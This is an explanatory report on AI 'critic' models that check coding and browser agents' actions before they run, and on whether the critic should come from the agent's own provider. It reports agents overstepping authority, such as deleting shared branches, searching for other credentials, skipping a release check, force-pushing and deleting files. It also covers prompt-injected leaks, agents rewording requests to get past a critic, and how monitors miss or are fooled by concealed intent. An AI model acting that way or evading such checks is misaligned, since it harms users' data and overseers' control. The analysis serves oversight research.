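# Independent AI critics that check an agent's actions, and the risk of relying on one provider

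## How a second model checks an agent's action before it runs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools to run commands, edit files, click through websites, send messages or make payments. A critic is a second model that judges a proposed action before it happens and approves it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Until recently, users had to approve most actions themselves, and they often did so out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made a critic the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI and Google have also built critics into their products.

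In all three cases the critic comes from the company that made the agent. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether that is enough. Some think the critic should come from a different company, and others would rely mainly on fixed limits and human approval.

### One action, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code project. A branch is a parallel line of work. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches those that look old, and issues a command to delete them.

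A language model can only produce text, so it issues a command by writing a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. Ordinary software around the model picks out the request, runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. When a critic is used, the software holds the request, such as a command to delete a file, so that the critic can check it before it runs.

Next the software gives the critic a description of the proposed action and the user's request, and the critic judges the action against written rules. What else the critic receives varies by system. Anthropic's software removes the agent's own prose and the results of earlier tool calls. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the critic in its coding agent Codex, describes a compact transcript that includes tool results and the agent's visible updates but not its hidden reasoning. According to *Architecting Security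 for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the critic in Google's Chrome browser receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content.

The critic then returns a verdict. Anthropic's critic would block the branch deletion, even though the command is fine as code, because the user's vague request didn't give permission for it. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion is irreversible.

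If the critic approves, the command runs. If it blocks the command, the software returns the refusal to the agent and tells it not to reach the same result by another route. The agent can then change its plan, for example by deleting only local branches or printing a list of candidates, or it can stop and ask the user. Codex passes on the critic's rationale, but in most current Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier".

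Both products also cap refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and Codex aborts the agent's turn after three in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. Without a cap, an agent could keep rewording a request until one version got through. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives this sort of gaming as the reason for stopping an agent after repeated denials.

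### Where the check sits

The simplest approach is to check every action, as Chrome's critic does. This requires an extra model call at each step, including steps that could do little harm.

Claude Code checks actions against an allow-list before sending any to the critic. It first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets through most read-only actions and most file edits inside the project folder, which version control can usually undo. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the critic. A broad rule, such as one that permits any command beginning with "python", permits anything a Python program can do, so Claude Code suspends such rules while the critic is on.

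A critic can also review only an agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but went instead to the critic, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

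This saving means that nobody reviews what the agent does before the critic is called. An agent in a sandbox without network access must ask before it can delete branches on the shared server, but it can still ruin files in the project folder without the critic checking.

### Review of finished work, and the origins of the critic

A critic of actions mostly checks whether the user authorised a step that may be impossible to undo. Models also review finished work, such as a completed change to a program, but there they mostly check whether the code is correct, and later testing may still catch a bug they miss. OpenAI trained a model to review code changes and accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that raises too many. That trade-off looks worse for a critic of actions, which could miss a command that deletes a database.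 Much of the research on second models concerns finished work, so its results apply only partly to checking actions.

The critic combines two earlier ideas, isolating a model from untrusted content and using one model to judge another's output. In April 2023 Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models to defend against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads are meant to divert it from the user's task. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools but never reads outside content such as e-mails and web pages, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary software passes material between them under variable names, so the privileged model can have a summary displayed without reading it. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", partly because it is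 so complicated to build. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which Willison explains addresses a flaw in the pattern by turning the user's request into a small program and checking the data that enters and leaves each step. Parker names both designs as partial inspiration for Chrome's critic, which keeps their isolation from untrusted content and adds a model that judges actions. Models that judge other models' output had meanwhile been developed for checking code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique ChatGPT's answers. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, though it also reported bugs that did not exist. CriticGPT and ChatGPT were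 trained from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, so even this early critic was closely related to the model it checked.

### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic distinguishes four causes, and they make quite different demands on a critic.

The branch deletion is a case of overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In another incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such behaviour is hard to catch because nothing about it looks hostile. The critic has to work out how much the user authorised, often from a few casual words.

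Sometimes an agent follows its instructions as it understands them but is wrong about the facts. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) relays a developer's account of an agent that deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds while clearing out a test folder. The folder contained 614 Windows links that looked like ordinary directories but pointed to the developer's live work. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar accident, in which the professor recovered his files from Dropbox. The article contrasts this with a case in April, when an agent met an obstacle and deleted a company's whole database on its own initiative. A critic that received only the request and the command would probably have approved clearing the test folder, since that was the task. To block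 it, the critic would have needed to know about the links. Claude Code now gives its critic some facts of this kind. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, the software checks for such changes itself and gives the critic the result.

In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to a certain address "for validation". A critic that never receives the file cannot be misled by it. Anthropic argues that the critic can also judge the action without the file, because sending passwords to an outside address conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it.

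Finally, an agent might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, at a time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was its critic. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their critic in this case, because a model that hides its intent can write a request that looks harmless. This is the only one of the four causes in which the agent may be working against the check.

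### Misses and false alarms

Two error rates measure how well a critic performs. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the critic has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 0.5%.

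| | Critic approves | Critic blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful actions | 2 | 18 |
| 9,980 harmless actions | about 9,930 | about 50 |

The critic blocks about 68 actions, and about 50 of those were harmless, so roughly three blocks in four are false alarms. In general, if a share *p* of actions is harmful, the miss rate is *m* and the false-block rate is *f*, the share of blocks that are correct is

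*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The ratio is poor more because harmful actions are rare than because the critic is weak. If 200 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about four in five of the same critic's blocks would be correct. The high share of false alarms is one reason to send a refusal back to the agent before involving the user. Each false alarm then usually requires only one retry, and the user avoids fifty needless interruptions.

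Lowering one of these two rates also tends to raise the other. An early version of Anthropic's critic used a quick filter that leaned towards blocking, followed by a slower second stage that rechecked whatever the filter had flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In the example above, the filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and let one or two harmful ones through, while the full critic would block about 40 harmless actions and let three or four harmful ones through.

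These miss rates are not very precise. The 17% rate comes from about nine misses in 52 overeager actions, and its standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. A miss rate measured on one cause of harm is also a poor guide to the rate on another. The same critic missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data, a third of its rate on overeager actions.

### What "independent" can mean

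*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) sets out a framework for the independence of a reviewing model. Four kinds of independence matter for critics that check actions, and a product can have any one of them without the others.

A critic can work in a fresh context, meaning a new session that doesn't include the conversation that produced the action, so the agent's earlier reasoning cannot anchor it. Song tested this on finished work, using 30 programs and texts with 150 planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups of reviewers also differed in whether they saw the original request, which makes the comparison somewhat harder to interpret. A critic that checks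 actions needs to see some of the conversation, because the user's permission is part of it. When Anthropic gave its critic only the tool calls, that version had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

A critic can also be independent because its role differs from the main agent's. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The critic only has to decide whether an action should run. A single model can provide this separation by filling both roles under different instructions.

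Developers can also restrict what the critic sees. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that a line such as "the user already approved this" cannot persuade the critic. It found that adding that prose and the tool results made the critic worse at catching overeager actions. But without the tool results, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the critic cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

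The critic can run on a different model from the agent and still depend on the same provider. Claude Code's critic runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the user has chosen for the agent. If the user chose Sonnet 5, the agent and critic run on the same model. If the user chose another Claude model, they run on two models from one provider. Even using a model from a different developer does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors, as Song notes.

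### Two ways to depend on one provider

A single point of failure is a component whose fault disables or corrupts the whole system. A provider that supplies both the agent and the critic can be a single point of failure in two ways.

The first is shared judgement. Suppose the agent takes "clean up old branches" to include the branches on the server, and the critic, trained by the same company on similar data, reads the phrase the same way. The critic approves the deletion, which goes ahead without warning. Statisticians call these correlated errors, meaning that the two models make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A critic's miss rate on a general test can therefore be lower than its miss rate on the actions this particular agent gets wrong, which is the rate that matters. If the critic shared every one of the agent's misjudgements, all 20 harmful actions in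 the example would pass, regardless of the test result.

When the agent and its critic share a provider, an outage, an exhausted quota, a suspended account or a withdrawn model can disable either or both, and people notice quickly. Anthropic's *Error reference* describes a mild case. When the critic's model is overloaded, Claude Code does not approve the pending action and tells the agent to try again shortly. Engineers call this failing closed, whereas a system that fails open lets actions run when the critic does not respond. The agent can still read, search and edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so the critic can be unavailable while the agent is still working. The cloud service that hosts the models may add another dependency. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, requests to the critic can keep failing until the customer's account has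 access to the critic model.

Using a critic from a second provider reduces the risk that both models make the same mistake, to the extent that the critic's errors differ from the agent's. But if the critic fails closed, meaning that actions are blocked when it is unavailable, an outage at either company is enough to stop the agent's work.

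## The view that a separate critic from the same provider is enough

A critic from a second provider costs money and adds another company whose outages can stop the work, so it is worth adding only if it catches something that a cheaper arrangement would miss. The argument for staying with one provider is that a second provider's critic would add little. On this view, the main problem is that the agent judges its own actions, and a developer can remove most of that problem by moving the judgement into a separate model call, giving that call one narrow job, and withholding the text most likely to sway it. The call can go to another model from the same company, or even to the same model.

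Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all built critics of this kind. Each combines its critic with other defences, and none claims that the critic alone makes an agent safe, so the view is slightly stronger than the companies' own claims. Most of the evidence for it still comes from their designs and test results.

### The pressure to finish the task

The case for separate roles rests on the pressure Trębacz and colleagues describe, which leads an agent trained to finish its task to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran the command with a flag that skips the check. That is a sensible thing to try if all that matters is finishing the release.

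A critic has no release to finish, and its instructions give it no goal that an approval would advance. Trębacz and colleagues add that a decision made in its own call is easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. A developer can run the critic on thousands of stored requests, count its errors, change a rule and run it again without changing the agent. If the agent approved its own actions, the decision would be mixed into the rest of its work and hard to test.

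This argument has two weak points. Developers also push the critic to block less, because a critic that blocks too much drives users back to modes with no checks. And OpenAI's documentation describes the Codex reviewer as itself a Codex agent with a narrower job, so the critic was probably trained to complete tasks too. New instructions may or may not be enough to cancel that training. Trębacz and colleagues do not compare their critic with an agent that approves its own requests, so evidence for that comparison has to come from elsewhere.

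### The same action, rated as the model's own

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate their own actions more leniently. They kept the action the same and changed how they presented it to the model that rated it. In the baseline format, the action appears in a user message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest who produced it. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes the action and rates it in a single reply. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic.

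One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems that come with tests. The models wrote patches, meaning small changes to a program, and the tests established which patches worked. The models then rated each patch for correctness. A useful rater gives working patches higher scores than broken ones, and a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) captures how reliably it does so. Pick one working patch and one broken patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the working patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

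AUROC = P(*r*₊ > *r*₋) + ½ P(*r*₊ = *r*₋),

where *r*₊ is the rating of the working patch and *r*₋ that of the broken one. A perfect rater scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that the raters ranked a working patch and a broken one in the wrong order in about 1, 8 and 11 of every 100 pairs, respectively. Most of the drop came from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. This error is especially serious because the check is meant to catch broken patches.

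The second experiment is closer to what a critic does. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files, disguised as notes from the project's maintainers, that asked for insecure code. They kept only the patches in which a model had complied, all of which deserved rejection, and asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch when it was their own work. Some individual ratings moved from one end of the scale to the other. For example, in a simulated office where an assistant could forward confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

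Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its rating. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, named another model or left the author out. The bias appears when the action is in the conversation as the model's own turn. A developer therefore doesn't need to hide from a critic that a sibling model proposed the action, as long as the critic reads it in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating code for harm, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

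The proposed remedy is to copy the transcript and the proposed action into a new context and ask for the judgement there. Developers have a reason to avoid this, because a follow-up question in the agent's own conversation can be cheaper if it reuses computation the provider has already done. They may also fail to notice the resulting bias. It was much weaker when models rated fixed examples written by other models, and developers often test monitors on fixed examples. A self-monitoring agent can therefore pass its tests but do worse in use.

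This is the best evidence for the one-provider view, but the paper gives the figure of 0.99 for two different comparisons. In one passage, it is the score for patches that models wrote themselves and then rated in a fresh context. In another, it is the score for a model rating patches by a different model, in the formats that present the patch as the rater's own. In the example that the paper plots, Claude Sonnet 4 rated code by GPT-5, so the two models came from different companies. Both results may well be correct, but only the first shows that a fresh context is enough without a change of model.

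Khullar and colleagues' experiments were also short and simple, and did not cover long sessions with many turns. The effect is not universal, since seven of the ten models were harsher on essays they had not written when those essays appeared as their own. A large effect is also hard to reconcile with Song's experiment on planted errors, in which a fresh session brought no significant improvement. The difference in tasks may explain this, because Song's reviewers had to find specific errors. A fresh context can remove a critic's bias in favour of an action, but it may not help the critic find an error that it could not find in its own session.

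### Chrome's critic and the least possible information

Google announced the User Alignment Critic for its Chrome browser in December 2025. Of the three systems, it goes furthest in withholding information.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt. A planning model from Google's Gemini family reads the shop's page and proposes the next action, such as adding a shirt to the cart. Text hidden in the page can steer this model. Before the browser acts, the critic, a separate model that Google also built with Gemini, receives metadata about the proposed action. It compares the action with the user's stated goal and approves or vetoes it. The browser carries out approved actions. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planning model, which makes a new plan and can return control to the user if it keeps failing. A variant of the critic helps enforce Chrome's limits on which websites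 the agent may use.

Parker concedes that this critic has less context but points out that it also has a simpler job. This trade-off looks good for some errors and poor for others. If the agent tries to open the user's e-mail while buying a shirt, the critic should be able to tell from the metadata that the action doesn't fit the goal. If the agent adds the wrong size or picks a seller with a bad reputation, the action still looks like shopping, and the critic can't read the page that would reveal the mistake.

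Nobody outside Google knows how often the critic gets either kind of case right. Parker mentions automated tests in which malicious sites try to derail the agent, and says engineers use the attack success rate to judge their changes, but he gives no figures. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same design to business customers, also without error rates. Chrome's critic is a clear example of the one-provider design, but so far there is almost no evidence from it that the design works.

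### Claude Code's three tiers and two stages

Anthropic released auto mode, the critic in Claude Code, in March 2026 and made it the default there five months later. In an October update, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans by the end of that month.

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. The first two skip the critic and cover read-only tools, actions the user has permitted, and edits inside the project folder. All other actions are in the third tier and go to the critic, including starting subagents (agents that take on part of the task).

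The critic follows a written template with more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security settings, running code from untrusted sources and bypassing review on shared systems. The template also has a short list of exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. The critic then considers what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a remark such as "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as authorisation. Under the template, the critic also judges commands by their real effect. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the critic examines the script, and it treats a chain of joined commands as a single action.

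Delegation needs extra checks because a subagent gets its instructions from the main agent, and those instructions would look like the user's to a critic watching only the subagent. Anthropic therefore runs the critic when the main agent delegates the work, while the critic can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request. It runs the critic again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has diverted it.

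In the critic's first stage, the quick filter, a model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers with a single word, without reasoning. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same input, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. The provider can therefore reuse almost all of the earlier computation.

This second stage cuts false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raises misses from 6.6% to 17% on overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic data leaks. Misses rise because the second stage checks only what the first has flagged, so it can release a harmful action but can never catch one that the first stage let through. The published rates imply that it releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, about 11% of the overeager ones and about 4% of the leaks. These rates show that it can distinguish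 harmful actions from harmless ones, though less well for overeager actions than for leaks.

The value of the second stage depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier invented case, with 20 harmful actions in every 10,000, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks but lets about two more harmful actions run. It is worth having as long as one harmful action does less harm than roughly 390 false blocks. If each false block takes half a minute to retry, 390 of them take a little over three hours. Many overeager actions do less harm than that, but deleting a production database does far more. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

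In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the critic had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. The agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history stored on the server, and the critic accepts the user's phrase as permission. In other cases, the critic treated one earlier approval as covering similar later actions. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

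Instructions may be a poor tool for this in any case. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an article on configuring Codex, summarises an experiment in which Kudum and colleagues asked four models to estimate the chance that a code patch would fail. They kept the patch and the evidence the same and changed only the stated harm of accepting a bad patch, from equal to the harm of rejecting a good one to ten times as great. That harm doesn't affect whether a patch works, so the estimates should not have changed. The average estimate moved by 9.6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 in Codex, 7.9 for a Mistral model and 6.8 for a DeepSeek model, but barely moved for xAI's Grok.

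Kudum and colleagues propose an even narrower job, in which the model only estimates the risk and ordinary software applies the policy. For a critic of actions the rule would be simple. Let *p* be the estimated probability that an action is harmful, *a* the cost of letting a harmful action run and *b* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Approving costs *pa* on average and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*b*, so the software should block whenever

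*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If a harmful action and a false block are equally bad, the threshold for blocking is a 50% probability of harm. If the harmful action is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. Anthropic instead puts its preference into the critic's prompt, by instructing it to err on the side of blocking. The experiment covered finished code and numerical estimates, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. It does suggest that the critic's "narrow" task could be made narrower, and a single provider could make that change on its own.

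### More facts, from better sources

Anthropic has changed the critic since March. It is now designed never to approve some actions, called hard denials, even at the user's request. One example is sending secrets to an outside address. The critic's input now also includes whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

Changes of this kind came partly from work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones the critic missed with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the critic, mainly by giving it more context about the project. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the critic caught about half of what it had previously missed and missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. Across all the attacks,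 seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the critic to them.

The improvement suggests that a critic doesn't always work better with less information. Chrome's critic gets almost none, but Claude Code's improved when engineers gave it more. OpenAI's reviewer of finished code also found more bugs and raised fewer false alarms once it could search the whole project and run the program. The source of the information seems to matter more than the amount. A web page or an agent's account of its own reasons can mislead a critic, but a fact that trusted software has looked up, such as whether a folder is public, is much harder to manipulate. The one-provider view is stronger when it relies on the critic getting trustworthy information rather than on the critic knowing little.

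Anthropic's August account gives no new miss rate for the 52 overeager actions or false-block rate for ordinary traffic. The 17% miss rate therefore describes the March critic, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the current critic's rate on that test is not public. The closest later figure comes from a study of human approvers, in which auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands the researchers planted.

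### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review, a critic for Codex, in April 2026. Codex calls the critic when the agent asks to run a command outside its sandbox, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside the permitted folders, use certain connected apps or open a new website. Requests to operate other desktop applications still go to the user.

The critic reads the transcript and the request, and can run read-only checks to get missing information, though it rarely does, according to OpenAI's documentation. It bases its verdict on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and gives a reason. After a denial, the user can approve that one action for a single retry. The critic reviews the retry too, taking the user's approval into account, and can deny it again if the policy does not allow users to waive the rule.

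In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, three questions reached the user instead of 720, which fits Trębacz and colleagues' claim of roughly 200 times fewer interruptions than under manual approval. They caution that the ratios depend on the task and on how the user set up the sandbox.

The false-block estimate comes from running the critic on requests that users had approved by hand. The critic approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is the false-block rate only if the users were right every time. People approve most requests out of habit, so the critic may have been right to block some requests that users approved without checking.

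For harmful actions they report recall, the share that the critic correctly denies. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions, so the critic missed 9.7%, and about one in ten of these actions would have run. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), another article for Codex users, misreads the same figure to mean that the critic will wrongly flag about one legitimate security operation in ten. Recall doesn't measure that, because it covers only harmful actions.

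In tests on synthetic prompt injections, the critic caught 99.3% of attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data to outsiders. That share fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data. They explain that the critic missed attacks mainly because it rated them as not serious enough, and that its ratings often matched their own.

All these figures belong to a critic that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so a newer critic may well do better. The product has changed since then. According to OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian-language page of its release notes, GPT-5.4 was due to be removed from Codex on August 31 for anyone who signs in with ChatGPT. The notice covers the models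 that users select and does not mention the critic. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* reports that version 0.146.1, on August 5, introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. In November, engineers were still changing what the critic receives. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's notices, lists changes in version 0.170.0 that reserve part of the critic's input for the results of certain commands and let it reuse its own review history. The entries give no error rates. The critic should be measured again with that history included, given what Khullar and colleagues found about models that see their own earlier turns.

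### Why the published figures cannot be compared

Put side by side, the companies' results invite a ranking.

| Critic | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls | 0.4% blocked in error |
| | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% missed |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% blocked |
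| | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed |
| | MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% of runs with no action blocked |
| Chrome | None published | |

Codex's miss rate for overeager actions in the table is about half of Claude Code's, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. OpenAI constructed its cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Invented cases can easily be more blatant than real ones, and so easier to catch, and neither company's account gives enough information to correct for that. The interval around Anthropic's figure is also wide, so the comparison would be uncertain even if the cases were alike.

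The false-block rates have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of the requests that crossed the sandbox boundary, while denials were 0.07% of everything the agent did. With a tighter sandbox, the same critic would review more trivial requests, so the percentages would change even if its judgement stayed the same.

MonitoringBench, a test of models that monitor agents, differs again because it concerns whole runs. OpenAI counts a run as caught if the critic would reject any action in it, which is an easier standard than catching each action. Suppose a critic misses 17% of harmful actions and a run contains two of them. If the misses were independent, the critic would miss both in only about 3% of such runs (0.17 × 0.17). They probably aren't independent, since a critic that has misread the user's request once is likely to misread it again at the next step. Even so, a rate per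 run can't be compared directly with a rate per action.

The companies also define harm differently. Auto-review is meant to catch actions that could cause serious or hard-to-reverse damage, while Anthropic's test set includes any action its employees would not have wanted. Every miss rate in the table also leaves out harmful actions that never reached the critic, such as a destructive edit inside the project folder. Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison of the two products, but it covered only hostile content, and the two products used different agents.

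So these figures don't establish which design is better. But in each case, a critic from the agent's own provider stopped most of the harmful actions its maker tested it on and blocked few harmless ones. The case for using a second provider therefore depends on whether its critic would catch the harmful actions that the first one missed.

### What the agent and its critic still share

Giving the critic a new context keeps the agent's conversation from influencing it, but doesn't change what the two models already have in common. Chrome's critic and planner are both built on Gemini, Claude models check Claude models, and one Codex agent reviews another. If their shared training has taught both models to read a casual phrase as permission, a new context will not help.

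Claude agents really attempted all 52 of the overeager actions in Anthropic's sample, so the critic's 17% miss rate already reflects any misjudgements that Claude models share. A defender of the single provider can fairly say that the critic stopped about five in six of its own model family's mistakes, even with shared blind spots counted. However, the sample contains only actions that a person refused or flagged, so it would leave out any mistake that looked reasonable to the agent, the critic and the employee alike.

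The critic missed the remaining sixth, mostly because it misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. Shared training could explain this, because the critic would find permission in the same words as the agent did. Vague requests could also explain it, since "clean up the PR" might mislead a model from any company. Running another provider's model on the same 52 actions would help distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic does not report having done so.

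The agent and the critic also share a policy, because the same company trains the agent, writes the critic's rules and decides what counts as a miss. OpenAI reports that the prompt injections its critic missed got through mainly because the critic judged them not serious enough. The company's own researchers often agreed, but a customer whose files were at stake might not have. OpenAI does publish its policy and let businesses replace part of it, and Anthropic lets users edit the block rules, the exceptions and the list of trusted systems. But someone has to notice a gap in the company's idea of harm before they can fill it, and neither the agent nor the critic is likely to point it out.

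A critic with the narrow job of judging one action at a time can approve a series of steps that are each acceptable but add up to something the user never wanted. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new long-running model after incidents, and had rebuilt its safeguards to follow whole sequences of actions. This is evidence against relying on a narrow critic alone, but because OpenAI made the change within one company, it is little evidence for or against using a second provider.

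Finally, a separate critic from the same provider does not remove the dependence on one supplier. If the provider suspends the customer's account, the agent and the critic both stop, even if the critic has a fresh context and a well-written policy.

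## The view that the critic should come from another provider

People who want the critic to come from another company think such a critic might have caught some of the overeager actions that Anthropic's critic let through. A model trained elsewhere might not interpret "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. GitHub, the code-hosting company, makes this argument for its own product, writing that a model reviewing its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots".

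A critic from another provider also applies that company's standard of harm. OpenAI's critic and researchers agreed that a prompt injection was not serious, but a company with a different standard might have built a critic that blocked it.

The last argument is that a company selling an agent has some commercial reason to go easy on it, because a critic that keeps blocking the agent makes the product look slow or unsafe. The same company chooses the tests, sets the threshold for blocking and decides which error rates to publish. Another provider has no stake in the agent's reputation, although it may be tempted to be too harsh if it sells a rival agent. This argument is about how companies tune their critics. The models themselves show little sign of favoritism, since Khullar and colleagues found that naming a patch's author barely changed its rating. Nobody seems to have measured whether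 companies go easy on their own agents, so almost all the evidence for using another provider's critic is about blind spots.

### Song's 900 reviews

The most detailed test is Song's experiment on fresh sessions, which also included reviewers from other companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction. In four of the ten conditions, the same Claude model reviewed the work, either in the original session or in a new one. In the other six, the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the user's original request. Each condition had 90 sessions, three for each of the 30 artefacts, for a total of 900.

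A single review by another provider's model did not clearly beat a single review by the same model. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, 32.3%, against 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not statistically significant. The case for a second provider looks better when reviews are paired and an error counts as found if either review caught it.

| Comparison | Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
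|---|---|---|
| All 30 artefacts | Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| 29 artefacts (one failed session left out) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more than the two Claude reviews (95% interval 6.7 to 22 points, p = .006 after correction for multiple comparisons). It found 4.1 points more than the two GPT-5.4 reviews, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3 points, adjusted p = .184).

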